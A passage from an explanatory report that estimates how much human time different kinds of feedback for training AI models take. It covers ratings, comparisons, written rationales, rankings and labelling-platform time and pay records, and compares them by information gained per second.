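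For the Reddit summaries, ticking a category would have been quicker but less useful. About 77% of the feedback concerned missing information, 16% accuracy, 5% coherence and 2% something else. With answers this predictable, a tick carries only about 1 bit of information on average. The developer would usually learn that something was missing, but not what it was.

Writing feedback on a short text can take less than three minutes. In *Help Me Write a Story*, Rashkin, Clark and colleagues (2025) asked 64 people to read very short stories, write their own feedback, and then answer multiple-choice questions about feedback from a language model. The median time for the whole task was 82.3 seconds. The researchers did not time the writing separately, but the comments averaged 56.5 characters, or about 17 seconds of typing, and people could enter "n/a" if they saw no problem. The writing came first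 partly to make people read the story carefully before judging the model's feedback.

### Was the written feedback worth three minutes?

Scheurer and colleagues had a language model rewrite each summary using the feedback, then trained another model on the rewrites. They also trained models on the comparisons and the ideal summaries. The hours in this table are the mean times multiplied by 5,000, the number of posts used for training. The last column shows how often people preferred a model's summary to one written by a person.

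| Feedback used | Human hours (estimate) | Preferred to a human summary |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 85 | 45.1% |
| Written feedback | 253 | 36.0% |
| Ideal summaries | 272 | 35.4% |
| Comparisons and written feedback | 339 | 50.8% |

Comparisons took a third as many hours as written feedback and gave a better result. However, the comparison method had the advantage of more computing power. It generated 64 summaries for each post and used a reward model to pick the best, while the models trained on feedback or ideal summaries produced just one. It also started from a model that could already follow instructions.

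Adding written feedback to the comparisons raised the result from 45.1% to 50.8% and took about 253 hours. In that time, people could have made nearly 15,000 more comparisons. Nobody tested that alternative, but the reward model was still improving with more data. Its accuracy at predicting people's choices rose from 67.2% after 1,000 comparisons to 73.4% after 5,000.

The value of feedback also depends on how much a model can fix without it. People preferred the rewritten summary to the original 63.9% of the time when the model had feedback and 59.4% of the time when it didn't. Three minutes of a person's time therefore raised the preference rate for a single rewrite by only 4.5 percentage points. The rewriting model was an early instruction-following version of GPT-3, and a newer model might gain more from the feedback or need it less.

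### What the original study of rationales measured

CH-Wang and colleagues support their explanation by citing *Using “Annotator Rationales” to Improve Machine Learning for Text Categorization* (Zaidan, Eisner and Piatko, 2007). They say it found that stating one's reasons adds little burden, but the times it reports are less encouraging.

Four annotators did three tasks with film reviews. In the first, they classified each review as positive or negative. In the second, they already knew the class and highlighted supporting passages, called rationales. In the third, they did both. Each task used 50 different reviews. Two annotators were researchers on the project. The other two were paid students who worked under more controlled conditions, with the tasks mixed together so that practice would not favour any one task.

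The paper gives times per kilobyte of text, because the reviews differed in length. This table converts them to seconds for an average review.

| Annotator | Classifying only (s) | Classifying and highlighting (s) | Ratio | Highlights per review | Extra seconds per highlight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student 1 | 62 | 99 | 1.6 | 5.0 | 7 |
| Student 2 | 28 | 124 | 4.5 | 10.1 | 10 |
| Researcher 1 | 37 | 71 | 1.9 | 6.5 | 5 |
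| Researcher 2 | 104 | 248 | 2.4 | 11.4 | 13 |

For three of the four, highlighting roughly doubled the time. Zaidan and colleagues call this a low overhead, which is reasonable given that people marked 5 to 11 passages for each yes/no label. They regard the task as close to a worst case and expect a smaller increase where each label needs fewer rationales. But a planner who read only the later citation might budget for a few per cent more time when the work could take twice as long.

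Student 2's times suggest why the overhead varies so much. At four words a second, an average review of roughly 700 words would take about three minutes to read. None of the annotators spent that long classifying one, and Student 2 spent only 28 seconds, so they must all have skimmed. Looking for passages to highlight probably made them read more. We can assume that a justification requires no extra reading only if annotators have already read the review to classify it.

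Asking for a label can also add little time when the annotator is already looking for evidence. The two students took about as long to highlight passages when they already knew the class as when they had to decide it themselves.

To train a classifier on the highlights, the researchers made an altered copy of each review with one highlighted passage deleted. They then required the classifier to be less confident about the altered copy. If **x** represents the words in a positive review, **v** the words in the altered copy, and **w** the weights that the classifier gives to words, the requirement is

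$$\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{x} - \mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{v} \ge \mu$$

where μ is the minimum drop in the score. The classifier could break this rule at a penalty, since some highlights are poor evidence.

The next table compares accuracy with annotation time. It assumes that classifying a review takes one unit of time and that classifying and highlighting takes two.

| Reviews classified | Reviews with highlights | Time (units) | Accuracy |
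|---|---|---|---|
| 1,600 | 0 | 1,600 | 88.5% |
| 800 | 400 | 1,200 | 89.2% |
| 800 | 800 | 1,600 | 89.3% |
| 1,600 | 800 | 2,400 | 91.7% |
| 1,600 | 1,600 | 3,200 | 92.2% |

Classifying 800 reviews and highlighting the reasons in half of them gave slightly better accuracy than classifying 1,600 reviews without highlights, and took three-quarters of the time. Highlighting the other half as well added almost no accuracy. A developer could therefore ask for reasons on a random half of the items and keep most of the benefit.

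At Student 2's ratio of 4.5, the second row would take 2,200 units instead of 1,200, and highlighting would no longer save time. The first three rows differ in accuracy by less than one percentage point on a test set of 200 reviews. All the training highlights came from one researcher, who was probably more thorough than a typical annotator. The classifier's only input was which words appeared in a review, so a modern language model might benefit by a different amount.

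### Required reasons from crowd workers

Later research tested the idea on people who rate how relevant web pages are to a search topic. McDonnell, Lease and colleagues, in *Why Is That Relevant?*, proposed requiring a rationale with every rating, partly because researchers otherwise can't see how a worker reached a decision. Kutlu, McDonnell and colleagues (2020), in *Annotator Rationales for Labeling Tasks in Crowdsourcing*, analysed more than 10,000 judgements from workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk and found that giving rationales added almost nothing to completion time once workers had experience with the task. The judgements were also more reliable.

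The result applies to experienced workers, so a company that asks each customer for one rating and one reason should not expect it. *The many benefits of annotator rationales for relevance judgments*, which also covers 10,000 judgements, makes the same qualification about experience.

Asking for reasons takes longer, but more reliable ratings can make up for the extra time because fewer are needed. For example, if two ratings with reasons are as reliable as the majority view of three without, requiring reasons saves time as long as it adds less than 50% to the time each rating takes. Reasons also make careless work easier to spot, because a worker who has not opened the page will struggle to invent a good one.

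### Asking which feature mattered

In a feature question, the person picks which property of the options decided their choice. This takes only a click, but the developer must be able to list the relevant properties in advance.

*Learning from Richer Human Guidance* (Basu, Singhal and Dragan, 2018) used feature questions to teach a simulated car how to drive. Participants chose between two short drives, then said which of seven features, such as speed or distance from other cars, was most responsible for their choice. The feature answer carries at most 2.8 bits, and the choice between drives carries at most 1 bit.

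Ten people answered 20 plain comparisons and 20 comparisons with a feature question. In later tests, they preferred the car trained with feature questions 74% of the time. The study reports no response times, so this is a gain per query but not necessarily per hour. If the feature question doubled the response time, a fair test would compare 20 queries with feature questions to 40 plain ones.

Feature questions may also have made the comparisons more reliable. In a small pilot, the reliability coefficient β was 1.6 for plain comparisons and 5.65 for comparisons with a feature question. For an option that leads by half a point, this raises the chance of choosing it from 69% to 94%. But the algorithm picked different pairs for comparisons with a feature question, favouring drives that differed in only a few ways. Those pairs may simply have been easier to judge, and possibly quicker.

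Peng, Sun and colleagues (2024) recorded time in *Pragmatic Feature Preferences*. They paid 36 people to choose between pictured mushrooms that varied in six features, such as colour and smell. Each person answered 30 queries of one type.

| Query type | Time compared with a plain comparison |
|---|---|
| Comparison plus a preference on every feature | Longer (p = 0.03) |
| The same, plus a written description of which features mattered | No significant difference (p = 0.41) |

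In the second result, one group had to do everything the other group did and then write a description, so the result can't mean that more questions take less time. Each group had only 12 people, so a few fast workers could have hidden the added time. Peng and colleagues do not report the times in seconds, so a planner can't tell how large an increase the study might have missed.

The participants were also given a rule for calculating how tasty each mushroom was from its features, rather than asked for their own tastes. They had therefore already worked out most of the feature answers by the time they made the comparison. Someone choosing between two summaries has no such rule and may need longer to say what mattered.

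The description can produce extra training data without further human time. If a person says only colour mattered, software can swap the other features between the two mushrooms and assume the preference stays the same. When one of six features matters, a single answer can produce up to 31 extra pairs. The researchers note that this is harder with text, because nobody can simply swap the toxicity of two passages.

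### Three kinds of counterfactual query

A counterfactual query asks a person about a changed case, which can be created automatically by swapping features or deleting a highlighted passage. The query can take three forms, which need very different amounts of work.

| Form | Question about the swimming-pool summary | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| Editing until the verdict changes | "What is the smallest change that would make you accept this?" | Finds and types an edit |
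| Judging a ready-made altered case | "Would you accept it if 'has closed' read 'may close'?" | Answers yes or no |
| Describing a hypothetical preference | "If the council had postponed its vote, what should the summary mention first?" | Imagines a situation and describes what they would want |

None of the studies described so far gives a separate time for any of these forms. The earlier estimate of 42 seconds for a rating with a counterfactual answer leaves out the time spent deciding, so it is unsuitable for budgeting. Times for corrections are no substitute either, because making a correction does not require finding the smallest change that matters.

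The time needed for an edit that changes the verdict can be broken down as

$$T = t_{\text{take in}} + k\,t_{\text{try}} + t_{\text{express}}$$

where k is the number of edits the person considers and t_try is the time needed to think of one and check whether it would change their mind. The swimming-pool summary has one obvious error, so k may be 1. If a summary also gets the costs wrong and leaves out the reason for the vote, no single edit may be enough, and the person has to test combinations. A study that used only texts with one error would therefore probably underestimate the time for ordinary outputs.

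These edits could still be worth more than highlights. Deleting a highlighted passage tells a classifier only that its score should fall by some amount. If a person edits a positive review until it becomes negative, the classifier should score the original at 1 or more and the edited version, **v**′, at −1 or less. Subtracting one from the other gives

$$\mathbf{w}\cdot(\mathbf{x} - \mathbf{v}') \ge 2$$

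The words that the person left alone are the same in both versions, so the edited words must account for the whole change in the verdict. The edited review is also normal text, whereas deleting "has closed" from the swimming-pool summary leaves "The council the pool". But each highlight took Zaidan and colleagues' annotators only 5 to 13 extra seconds, and software made the altered copies. An edit that takes a minute would need to be several times as useful as a highlight to justify the extra time.

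Judging a ready-made altered case should need less typing, but many changes will not affect the verdict. Rashkin and colleagues altered stories by deleting a random sentence, swapping two sentences, or translating the story into German and back ten times. When a language model called a story perfect, people agreed 58% of the time if the story was unaltered and 42% of the time if a sentence had been deleted. If the two groups of stories were otherwise alike, a deletion changed the overall verdict on only about one story in six.

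A planner should therefore count the time per changed verdict rather than per question. If each judgement takes T seconds and a share f of the altered cases changes the verdict, each changed verdict takes T/f seconds on average. Choosing alterations with a language model, or from passages that people have already highlighted, would probably raise f.

Hypothetical questions need little reading, but the answers may be wrong. Basu and colleagues describe earlier research in which people said they wanted a self-driving car to drive as they do, but preferred a more defensive car when they experienced the options. For a new kind of behaviour, showing people an example may be worth the extra time.

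Anyone who plans to use counterfactual queries needs to time them in a pilot. For edits, it helps to log how many changes the person tries and undoes, and to ask a second person whether the final version changes the verdict. If the logarithms of the times have a standard deviation of 0.8, as in the earlier example, an estimate of the typical time from 50 answers would fall between roughly 20% below and 25% above the true value. This assumes the answers come from 50 different people working on different texts. Fifty answers from five people would give a less precise estimate, because one slow person would affect ten of them.

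## Time and pay data from labelling platforms

A pilot study might produce 50 response times. Labelling platforms, which recruit people online and pay them to answer feedback queries, have records of far more answers. But they keep these records to manage deadlines and pay, and the figures can differ a lot from the time people spent working.

### What the records measure

| Record | What it measures | How it differs from working time |
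|---|---|---|
| Time on task | The time from accepting or opening a task to submitting it | Includes breaks, but leaves out instructions read beforehand |
| Time limit | The longest a worker may take | Gives a maximum, not an average |
| Estimated time | How long the customer expects a task to take, as a basis for pay | May not match how long people really took |
| Rejected or abandoned work | Answers that the customer refused or the worker never finished | Took time, but may be missing from the finished data set |

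Someone who opens a task and then goes to lunch can add half an hour to the task's recorded time. The inactivity rules described earlier can remove such breaks, but only if the platform logs clicks and scrolling as well as start and end times.

Recorded times are also too long when workers accept tasks in batches. Suppose a worker accepts five two-minute tasks at once, so that nobody else takes them, and does them one after another. If the platform times each task from acceptance, it records 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 minutes. The average is 6 minutes, three times the true figure. Measuring from one submission to the next avoids this error.

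Workers also spend time before any timer starts. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a union-backed report on US data workers by AWU-CWA and TechEquity, covers problems including unpaid training time and waiting for work. Twenty minutes spent reading instructions adds two minutes per task for someone who does ten tasks, but about a second per task for someone who does 1,000.

A fixed price per task rewards hurrying, while an hourly wage gives people a reason to take as long as the limit allows. A platform can also push hourly workers to hurry by scoring them on speed. In the blog post *digital boss*, Salomons (2026) describes a job training AI systems where tasks had timers and software calculated performance from the time each task took.

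### Toloka's account of an alignment data set

In *Modeling human preference*, a post on the blog of the labelling firm Toloka, Butenko describes collecting human judgements on 1,242 pairs of responses from five language models. Annotators compared each pair on relevance, naturalness, truthfulness, safety and overall quality, and usually wrote two or three sentences to explain each choice. A task took 10 to 15 minutes on average. This figure is the company's own, and Butenko does not explain how the time was measured.

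The figure is plausible given how much annotators had to write. Five explanations of two or three sentences each might total 150–225 words, which take about 4 to 6 minutes to type. Some responses also took several minutes to read, and annotators had to check facts and give sources when they judged truthfulness.

However, the average leaves out the slowest tasks, because annotators were told to skip anything that would take over 30 minutes or needed university-level knowledge. If one task in ten would have taken 40 minutes and the rest averaged 12, the average for all tasks would be 14.8 minutes. Skipping also takes time, since the annotator has to read enough of a task to see that it is too long.

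Each annotator could do at most 30 tasks a day. This cap was meant to prevent bias, because some people completed far more tasks than others. At 10 to 15 minutes each, 30 tasks take 5 to 7.5 hours, so the cap would not have done much to prevent fatigue.

If one person judged each pair, the whole data set took 207 to 310 hours, not counting training. Every annotator first completed five practice tasks, which would take about an hour at the average speed, and the team wrote detailed feedback on each one.

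### Working out time from pay

Dividing a study's total payment by its hourly rate gives the number of paid hours. Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, hired six people through Prolific to label 5,000 German TikTok comments. The labellers marked whether each comment referred to immigrants or immigration policy, and whether it portrayed immigrants negatively. The researchers paid £234 at £9 an hour, which implies 26 paid hours, or about 19 seconds per comment.

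That would be the time per label if each comment had only one label, but many had three or six.

| Phase | Comments | Labels | Paid hours | Seconds per label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qualification test (six people per comment) | 50 | 300 | 2 | 24 |
| Pilot (six people per comment) | 200 | 1,200 | 6 | 18 |
| Main round (950 comments with three people, 3,800 with one) | 4,750 | 6,650 | 18 | 9.7 |
| Total | 5,000 | 8,150 | 26 | 11.5 |

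The correct figure is therefore 11.5 paid seconds per label. This is planned time, because the researchers paid for 20 minutes, one hour and three hours of work regardless of how quickly people finished. The drop from 24 seconds to under 10 shows only how much time the researchers allowed, not that people got faster with practice.

They may have allowed too little time per comment in the main round. Comments in the pool they sampled from averaged 16 words, which take 4 seconds to read. Two clicks at the speed assumed earlier take another 4 seconds, leaving less than 2 seconds to decide whether a comment is hostile. Anyone who needed longer earned less than £9 an hour.

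Including the platform fee can also inflate the estimate of hours worked. Prolific charged £77.92, a third of the workers' pay, which brought the total to about £312, or $416. Dividing that total by the hourly rate would give 35 hours instead of 26.

However, the total leaves out some work. Eight people took the qualification test, but £18 covers only six at £9 an hour for 20 minutes each. The researchers also excluded an earlier pilot, in which ten people answered a single question about each comment and agreed so little that the team redesigned the task.

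Estimating time from pay requires the actual hourly rate, because rates vary too much to guess. AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card* compares pay advertised to US residents in December 2026. For a typical kind of work, the best-paying platform offered 4.35 times as much as the worst-paying one. The same payment could therefore represent an hour of work on one platform and about 14 minutes on another.

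Pay rates can differ widely even within one project. According to Outlook Business' *Google's AI Moderators Fired for Demanding Better Pay, Trying to Unionise*, the contractor GlobalLogic first paid specialist raters of Google's AI products $28–32 an hour, then hired others through third parties at $18–22. At $30 an hour, $5 would buy 10 minutes of work, compared with 15 minutes at $20.

### What model-made labels saved

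Hakimi and colleagues asked whether a language model could replace the human labels used to train a classifier for hostile comments. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 labelled 25,974 comments for $28. Filtering the original comments by topic with another model cost a further $6.14. In three of four tests, classifiers trained on all of GPT-5.2's labels did better than those trained on 3,800 human labels.

The researchers put the cost of those 3,800 human labels at $316, more than ten times the cost of the model's labels. But they split the $416 total between training and testing by number of comments, and the 1,200 test comments had several labels each. Splitting it by number of labels gives $194 for training and $222 for testing.

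The model's labels are still far cheaper, at about a tenth of a cent each compared with 5 cents for a human label. The saving on the whole project is proportionally smaller, because the researchers needed the human test labels either way to check the classifiers. Replacing only the training labels would cut the total cost from about $422 to $256, including the filtering, and save about 12 of the 26 paid hours.

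### Reviews, discarded answers and repeated work

Giving one answer can take a small part of the total human time spent on a finished item. *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) describes a data set from the chipmaker NVIDIA in which people rated responses on five qualities, such as helpfulness and correctness. At least three people rated each response, and two more rated it if the first three disagreed strongly, for an average of 3.41 raters per response. The labelling company Scale AI then put every annotation through at least two human reviews, as it had for the original *HelpSteer* (2023). The final data set excludes about half of all annotations.

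A rough formula for the human time behind each finished item is

$$T_{\text{finished}} = \frac{k\,T\,(1 + m\,r)}{1 - d}$$

where T is the time for one rating, k is the number of ratings kept per item, m is the number of reviews, r is the length of a review as a share of T, and d is the share of ratings discarded. For *HelpSteer2*, k is 3, m is 2 and d is about 0.5. The paper does not report how long a review took. If it took a quarter as long as a rating, each finished item would need nine times the time for one rating, so a five-minute rating would become 45 minutes of work. Even with instant reviews, the multiple would be six.

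The extra work improved the ratings, raising agreement on helpfulness from 0.47 to 0.71 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. Part of the increase came from clearer guidelines, and part from keeping only the three ratings that agreed most.

Some projects also pay for the same work twice. *HelpSteer3* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) had one group of people write feedback on responses and another group edit the responses to follow it. Early on, many editors ignored the feedback and changed what they thought needed changing, so the vendors' workers had to redo those tasks. For general and scientific responses, the finished data set contains 6,044 edits, and the researchers also kept 3,274 rejected ones, so people probably made more than half of the finished edits at least twice.

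The rejected edits show one effect of an incentive to hurry. They shortened the response by 122 characters on average, while the accepted versions lengthened it by 33. The researchers point out that deleting text is easier than writing it, and that editors had a reason to overlook problems that would require major changes. The people who wrote the feedback had no such reason, because someone else would do the editing. Short editing times in a platform's records may therefore partly reflect problems that editors chose not to fix.

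### Long tasks missing from published data

*HelpSteer3* excluded conversations of more than 4,000 words and prompts that needed responses of more than 2,000 words, because longer texts take more effort than NVIDIA had agreed with its vendors. At four words a second, reading a 4,000-word conversation alone takes nearly 17 minutes.

The tasks that remained were much shorter. In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) asked people to compare pairs of responses from the same project and justify each choice in 10–50 words. The average conversation and its two responses came to about 6,000 characters, or roughly 1,000 words. Reading them takes about 4 minutes and typing the justification takes 15 to 75 seconds, which suggests around 5 minutes per comparison, plus any time spent checking facts online.

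Filtering by agreement probably removes slow tasks too. *HelpSteer2* and *HelpSteer3-Preference* both dropped items on which people disagreed too much. These items probably include close calls, which take longer to decide.

*HelpSteer3* excluded responses from editing if most people called them perfectly helpful, because there was little to improve, or not helpful, because they needed a complete rewrite. Editing times from this project would therefore leave out both quick checks of good responses and the slowest corrections.

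These exclusions make sense for building a training set, but they make published data a poor guide to how long harder work takes. Timing a few people on *HelpSteer3-Preference* would show how long it takes to compare responses of moderate length with a fairly clear winner. Estimating the time for long reports or records of an AI agent's work would require longer samples, including those that annotators would normally skip.

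### Time limits for Google's raters

Google uses thousands of raters, employed by GlobalLogic and other contractors, to judge answers from products such as its Gemini chatbot. Briefly's *How thousands of 'overworked, underpaid' humans train Google's AI to seem smart*, a summary of a September 2025 *Guardian* article, describes a rater who had to complete dozens of tasks a day, with roughly ten minutes for each. The *Guardian* interviewed ten current and former GlobalLogic employees, according to an extract that mspohr posted on the discussion site Slashdot. In a Slashdot comment (2025), apparently about the same article, a reader recalls that the time per item fell from 30 minutes to 15.

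Earlier limits may have been tighter. Popular Science's *Google’s AI contractors say they are underpaid, overworked, and ‘scared’* cites a Bloomberg report that raters of Bard, Gemini's predecessor, sometimes had as little as three minutes. These figures come from workers' accounts and internal documents, not timing logs, so they show how much time some raters were given but not how long a typical task took.

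Whether such limits are tight depends on the task. Rating the swimming-pool summary takes about 277 seconds for someone who has to read the newspaper article first. A ten-minute limit leaves more than five minutes for deciding and checking. With a three-minute limit, the person could read only about 700 of the article's 1,100 words and would have to skim or guess. Toloka's task, which requires five written explanations, would often take longer than ten minutes.

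A time limit well above the average can still affect many tasks, because response times have a long tail. Suppose the median task takes 5 minutes and the logarithms of the times have a standard deviation of 0.8, as in the earlier examples. The mean is then 6.9 minutes, but 19% of attempts would exceed a ten-minute limit.

Salomons describes software that reassigned a task when the first worker ran out of time. If a platform with a ten-minute limit did this and recorded only completed attempts, it would report an average of 4.5 minutes. The abandoned attempts would add 2.4 minutes of work per completed task, bringing the total back to 6.9 minutes. If people worked at the same speed as before, the limit would make tasks look a third quicker without saving any time. The true total could be higher, because a task that was too long for one person will often be too long for the next.

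### Speed and the quality of judgements

In practice, people do speed up. Salomons describes having to rush despite being a fast typist, and calls strict limits on work that needs accuracy "a crazy reverse incentive". This is one worker's experience, and it doesn't include any measure of how the answers changed.

The drift-diffusion model gives a rough idea of what rushing could cost. A person under time pressure lowers the threshold a and so decides on less evidence. Halving the threshold in the earlier example, for a summary that leads by two points, gives:

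| | Unhurried | Hurried |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding (s) | 15 | 5 |
| Reading and deciding (s) | 65 | 55 |
| Chance of choosing the better summary | 88% | 73% |

Hurrying saves about 16% of the total time but more than doubles the error rate, from 12% to 27%. A majority vote of five hurried people would be about as accurate as one unhurried person but would take 273 seconds of human time instead of 65.

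The loss could be greater if people also skip some of the reading, since the model assumes they finish it. It would be smaller for easy choices, where even a hurried person is usually right. A generous limit might only discourage people from leaving tasks open. We can't tell from the fall in quality among the crowd workers in *In Crowd Veritas* how much speed matters, because they may also have been getting tired.

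A platform could measure the effect of time limits directly by randomly assigning workers different limits on the same items, some with known answers. It would also need to count the attempts that ran out of time. Otherwise the hardest items would drop out of the groups with the shortest limits, and those groups' answers would look more accurate than they were.

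## Choosing queries by information per second

Response times alone can't settle which query to ask. A thumbs up is quick to give, but it is a waste of time if the reward model could already predict it. The information rate takes both time and information into account. It is the information that a query q is expected to provide, divided by its expected response time:

$$R(q) = \frac{I(q)}{E[t(q)]}$$

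A system that uses this rule calculates the rate for every query it could ask, asks the one with the highest rate, learns from the answer and repeats.

### Calculating the rate

The calculation starts with a belief, which is a probability for each thing the person might want. For example, a system might assign equal probability to a newspaper editor caring mainly about accuracy and caring mainly about completeness. Real systems represent many more possibilities, often by keeping a sample of possible reward models.

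The system also needs a model of how the person answers. It could ask the editor to compare two summaries of the swimming-pool article, one complete but wrong about the vote, and the other right about the vote but missing the costs. If the summary that suits the editor scores two points higher, the Bradley-Terry model gives an 88% chance that the editor picks it. Or the system could ask for a thumbs up or down on the first summary alone. Let's assume an editor who wants completeness gives it a thumbs up 80% of the time, and one who wants accuracy does so 20% of the time.

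Entropy, written H, measures in bits how unpredictable something is. If the possible answers have probabilities p, their entropy is −Σ p log₂ p. The expected information is then

$$I(q) = H(\text{answer}) - H(\text{answer} \mid \text{what the person wants})$$

The first term is how unpredictable the answer is now. The second is how unpredictable it would still be if the system knew what the editor wanted, since people don't always answer consistently. In the comparison, the editor is equally likely to pick either summary, so the first term is 1 bit. Knowing what the editor wanted would give the system an 88% chance of predicting the pick, so the second term is 0.53 bits. Subtracting it leaves 0.47 bits of information from the comparison. The same calculation gives 0.28 bits for the thumbs up or down.

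Dividing by the illustrative times from the first section gives the rates:

| Query | Information (bits) | Seconds if the editor knows the article | Bits per minute | Seconds if the editor must read it | Bits per minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thumbs up or down | 0.28 | 27 | 0.62 | 277 | 0.060 |
| Comparison | 0.47 | 52 | 0.55 | 302 | 0.094 |

An editor who knows the article gives more information per second with a thumbs up or down. An editor who has to read it first gives more with a comparison, because the second summary adds only 9% to the total time but 70% to the information.

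If the editor picks the accurate summary, the system raises its probability that they care mainly about accuracy from 50% to 88%. A second comparison of the same kind would then provide only 0.21 bits, so the system has to recalculate the rates after each answer.

Choosing queries one at a time undervalues the first question about an article. The editor has to read the article to answer it, but can then answer every further question about that article quickly. A developer can avoid this problem by calculating one rate for a whole batch of questions about the same article.

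### Models for other kinds of answer

Each query type needs its own answer model, but all the models can refer to the same underlying reward. *MAVRL* (Baur, Metz and colleagues, 2026) combines comparisons, demonstrations, ratings and stops in this way. A stop is a signal to end the system's attempt because it is going badly.

| Query type | A common model of the answer |
|---|---|
| Rating | The person judges the output's value with some error, then gives the score whose range contains it |
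| Comparison | The chance of choosing an item grows with its lead over the other |
| Ranking | The person picks the best item, then the best of those left, and so on |
| Correction | The person prefers the corrected version to the original |
| Demonstration | At each step, the person is more likely to take actions that lead to a higher reward |

A written justification is harder to model this way because nobody can list all the reasons a person might give. The formula therefore can't easily predict a justification's value, but developers can still time justifications and test how much they improve training, as earlier studies did.

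### Labelling, selecting and ranking words

Martín-Urcelay and colleagues tested the information rate using response times from real people. Their system represents each word as 300 numbers and learns a boundary between positive and negative words. Words further from the boundary tend to have more strongly positive or negative ratings, so an answer about which of several words is most positive helps locate the boundary.

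The system can ask for a label, a selection, or a ranking. A label is a positive or negative rating of one word. For a selection, the person picks the most positive or most negative word from a list and labels it. For a ranking, the person orders the whole list and marks where the positive words end.

To measure response times, the researchers recruited 101 people through Prolific and showed them lists of two to eight words. Each person answered 20 selections and 20 rankings, plus five check questions of each type, and half the participants started with rankings. For a list of n words, the fitted times in seconds were

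$$t_{\text{select}} = 4.01 + 0.63\,n \qquad\qquad t_{\text{rank}} = -0.32 + 4.41\,n$$

Each extra word adds much more time to a ranking than to a selection because the person has to place the word as well as read it. List length explained only 11% of the variation in selection times and 37% in ranking times, so the formulas are better for estimating totals than for predicting how long one answer will take.

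The researchers then simulated how many answers the system would need to classify words with 75% accuracy. Multiplying these numbers by the response times gives the total human time:

| | Label one word | Select from four | Rank four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum information per query (bits) | 1 | 3 | 6.9 |
| Seconds per query | 4.37 | 6.53 | 17.32 |
| Queries needed | 1,310 | 468 | 191 |
| Total time (minutes) | 95 | 51 | 55 |
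| Reduction in queries | – | 64% | 85% |
| Reduction in time | – | 47% | 42% |

Ranking cuts the number of queries by 85% but the time by only 42%, because each ranking takes about four times as long as a label. (The paper's own table gives the maximum for a ranking as about 4.3 bits, but its formula gives 6.9.)

The time for a label is the least certain figure in the table, because the paper doesn't describe timing any single labels. The 4.37 seconds is the average of what the two formulas give for a list of one word. If a label took 3 seconds, labelling would need 66 minutes in total, and selection would save 22% of that time and ranking 16%.

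### Why selection came out slightly ahead

Ranking four words takes 2.65 times as long as selecting from four, so it must provide more than 2.65 times as much information per query to be the better choice. Martín-Urcelay and colleagues predicted that ranking would have a higher information rate than selection at every list length. In the simulations, however, selection needed only 2.45 times as many queries as ranking.

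One possible reason is that the researchers estimated the information from a small number of calculations and assumed that the ratio between query types would stay constant. Another is that the system learns from a ranking by treating it as a series of selections, an approximation that may lose some of the information. Reaching 75% accuracy may also take different amounts of information depending on which words the answers cover.

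The four-minute difference is too small to show which is faster. Elsewhere, the paper gives rounded figures of 500 selections and 196 rankings, which would take 54 and 57 minutes. All these figures are averages over ten simulated runs.

Discarded answers may matter more. The researchers excluded anyone who got any check question wrong, which left 83 people for selection and 63 for ranking. If a company paid all 101 people and discarded answers at the same rates, the paid time would be 62 minutes for selection and 88 for ranking. A confusing interface may be why more people failed the ranking checks, in which case better instructions would narrow the gap.

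### The 57% saving and the best list length

According to the paper's abstract, the method reduces learning time by more than 57% compared with labelling, a larger saving than either four-word query achieved. The saving apparently comes from ranking ten words, which had the highest predicted information rate. If the figure applies to the same accuracy target, the total time would fall from 95 minutes to about 41.

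Longer lists help with ranking because each new word can go in more places than the one before. Adding a fourth word to a list of three raises the maximum information by 2.3 bits, while adding a tenth to a list of nine raises it by 3.5. Each addition takes 4.41 seconds according to the formula.

But the researchers didn't time lists longer than eight words, so the time for ranking ten is extrapolated. They also fitted a curve in which time grows with the square of the list length, as it might if people compare each word with many of the others. A statistical test favoured the straight line, but the curve explained almost as much of the variation (36% compared with 37%). If time followed the curve and each ranking gave the maximum information, the best length would be seven or eight words.

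For selection, the predicted rate peaked at three words. The maximum information grows slowly, from 2.6 bits for three words to 4.3 for ten, while the time rises from 5.9 to 10.3 seconds. If every answer gave the maximum information, five words would be best. The predicted optimum is probably lower because people make mistakes when words are similarly positive, so extra words add less information than the maximum.

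The best query also depends on the interface. When the researchers assumed different response times, selecting from two words became the best option. A team with its own labelling software should therefore measure its own response times rather than copy the ten-word list.

The response times came from people, but the answers used to test learning were simulated. For each word, the simulation drew a score at random from a distribution based on people's ratings, then used the scores to produce labels, selections and rankings. Simulated annotators don't get tired or careless near the end of a long list, so real rankings of ten words may be less useful than the results suggest.

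The researchers also simulated judgements of landscape photographs. To reach 63% accuracy, the system needed 84% fewer rankings than labels. Rankings would save time only if each took less than about six times as long as a label, and nobody timed people ranking the photographs.

### When queries take different amounts of time

Many selection methods count queries and ignore time. For example, in *Active Query Selection for Crowd-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Erskine, Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez (2025) estimate how reliable each person is, then ask for feedback on the actions with the highest entropy.

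Ignoring answer time can be a serious mistake when items differ in length. At four words a second, someone who knows the background takes about 52 seconds to compare two 100-word summaries and about 502 seconds to compare two 1,000-word reports. A method that ignores time will choose the reports even if they provide only slightly more information, although they would have to provide nearly ten times as much to match the summaries' information per second.

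Martín-Urcelay and colleagues cite Settles, Craven and Friedland's *Active Learning with Real Annotation Costs* (2008) among earlier work showing that some queries take longer to answer than others. *Assessing the Costs of Sampling Methods in Active Learning for Annotation* (Haertel, Ringger and colleagues, 2008) compared selection methods using a model of annotation time. By that model's estimate, active selection reached 96.5% accuracy on one word-tagging task in 77% fewer hours than random selection.

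Haertel, Ringger and colleagues later studied when it works to choose items by weighing estimated benefit against estimated cost, in *An Analytic and Empirical Evaluation of Return-on-Investment-Based Active Learning* (2015). The information rate is one version of this approach, with bits as the benefit and seconds as the cost.

Informative questions do not always take longer to answer. Martín-Urcelay and colleagues compared response times for queries that their system chose at the start of learning, after about 200 rounds and after about 1,000. The stage of learning made no detectable difference once they accounted for list length (p = 0.90), although they had suspected that later queries would be harder.

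The information formula also gives close comparisons, which are slow, a low value because their answers are mostly noise. *Asking Easy Questions* applies this idea to robots by considering how easily a person can answer as well as how uncertain the robot is. In simulations and a user study, this produced easier questions and faster learning.

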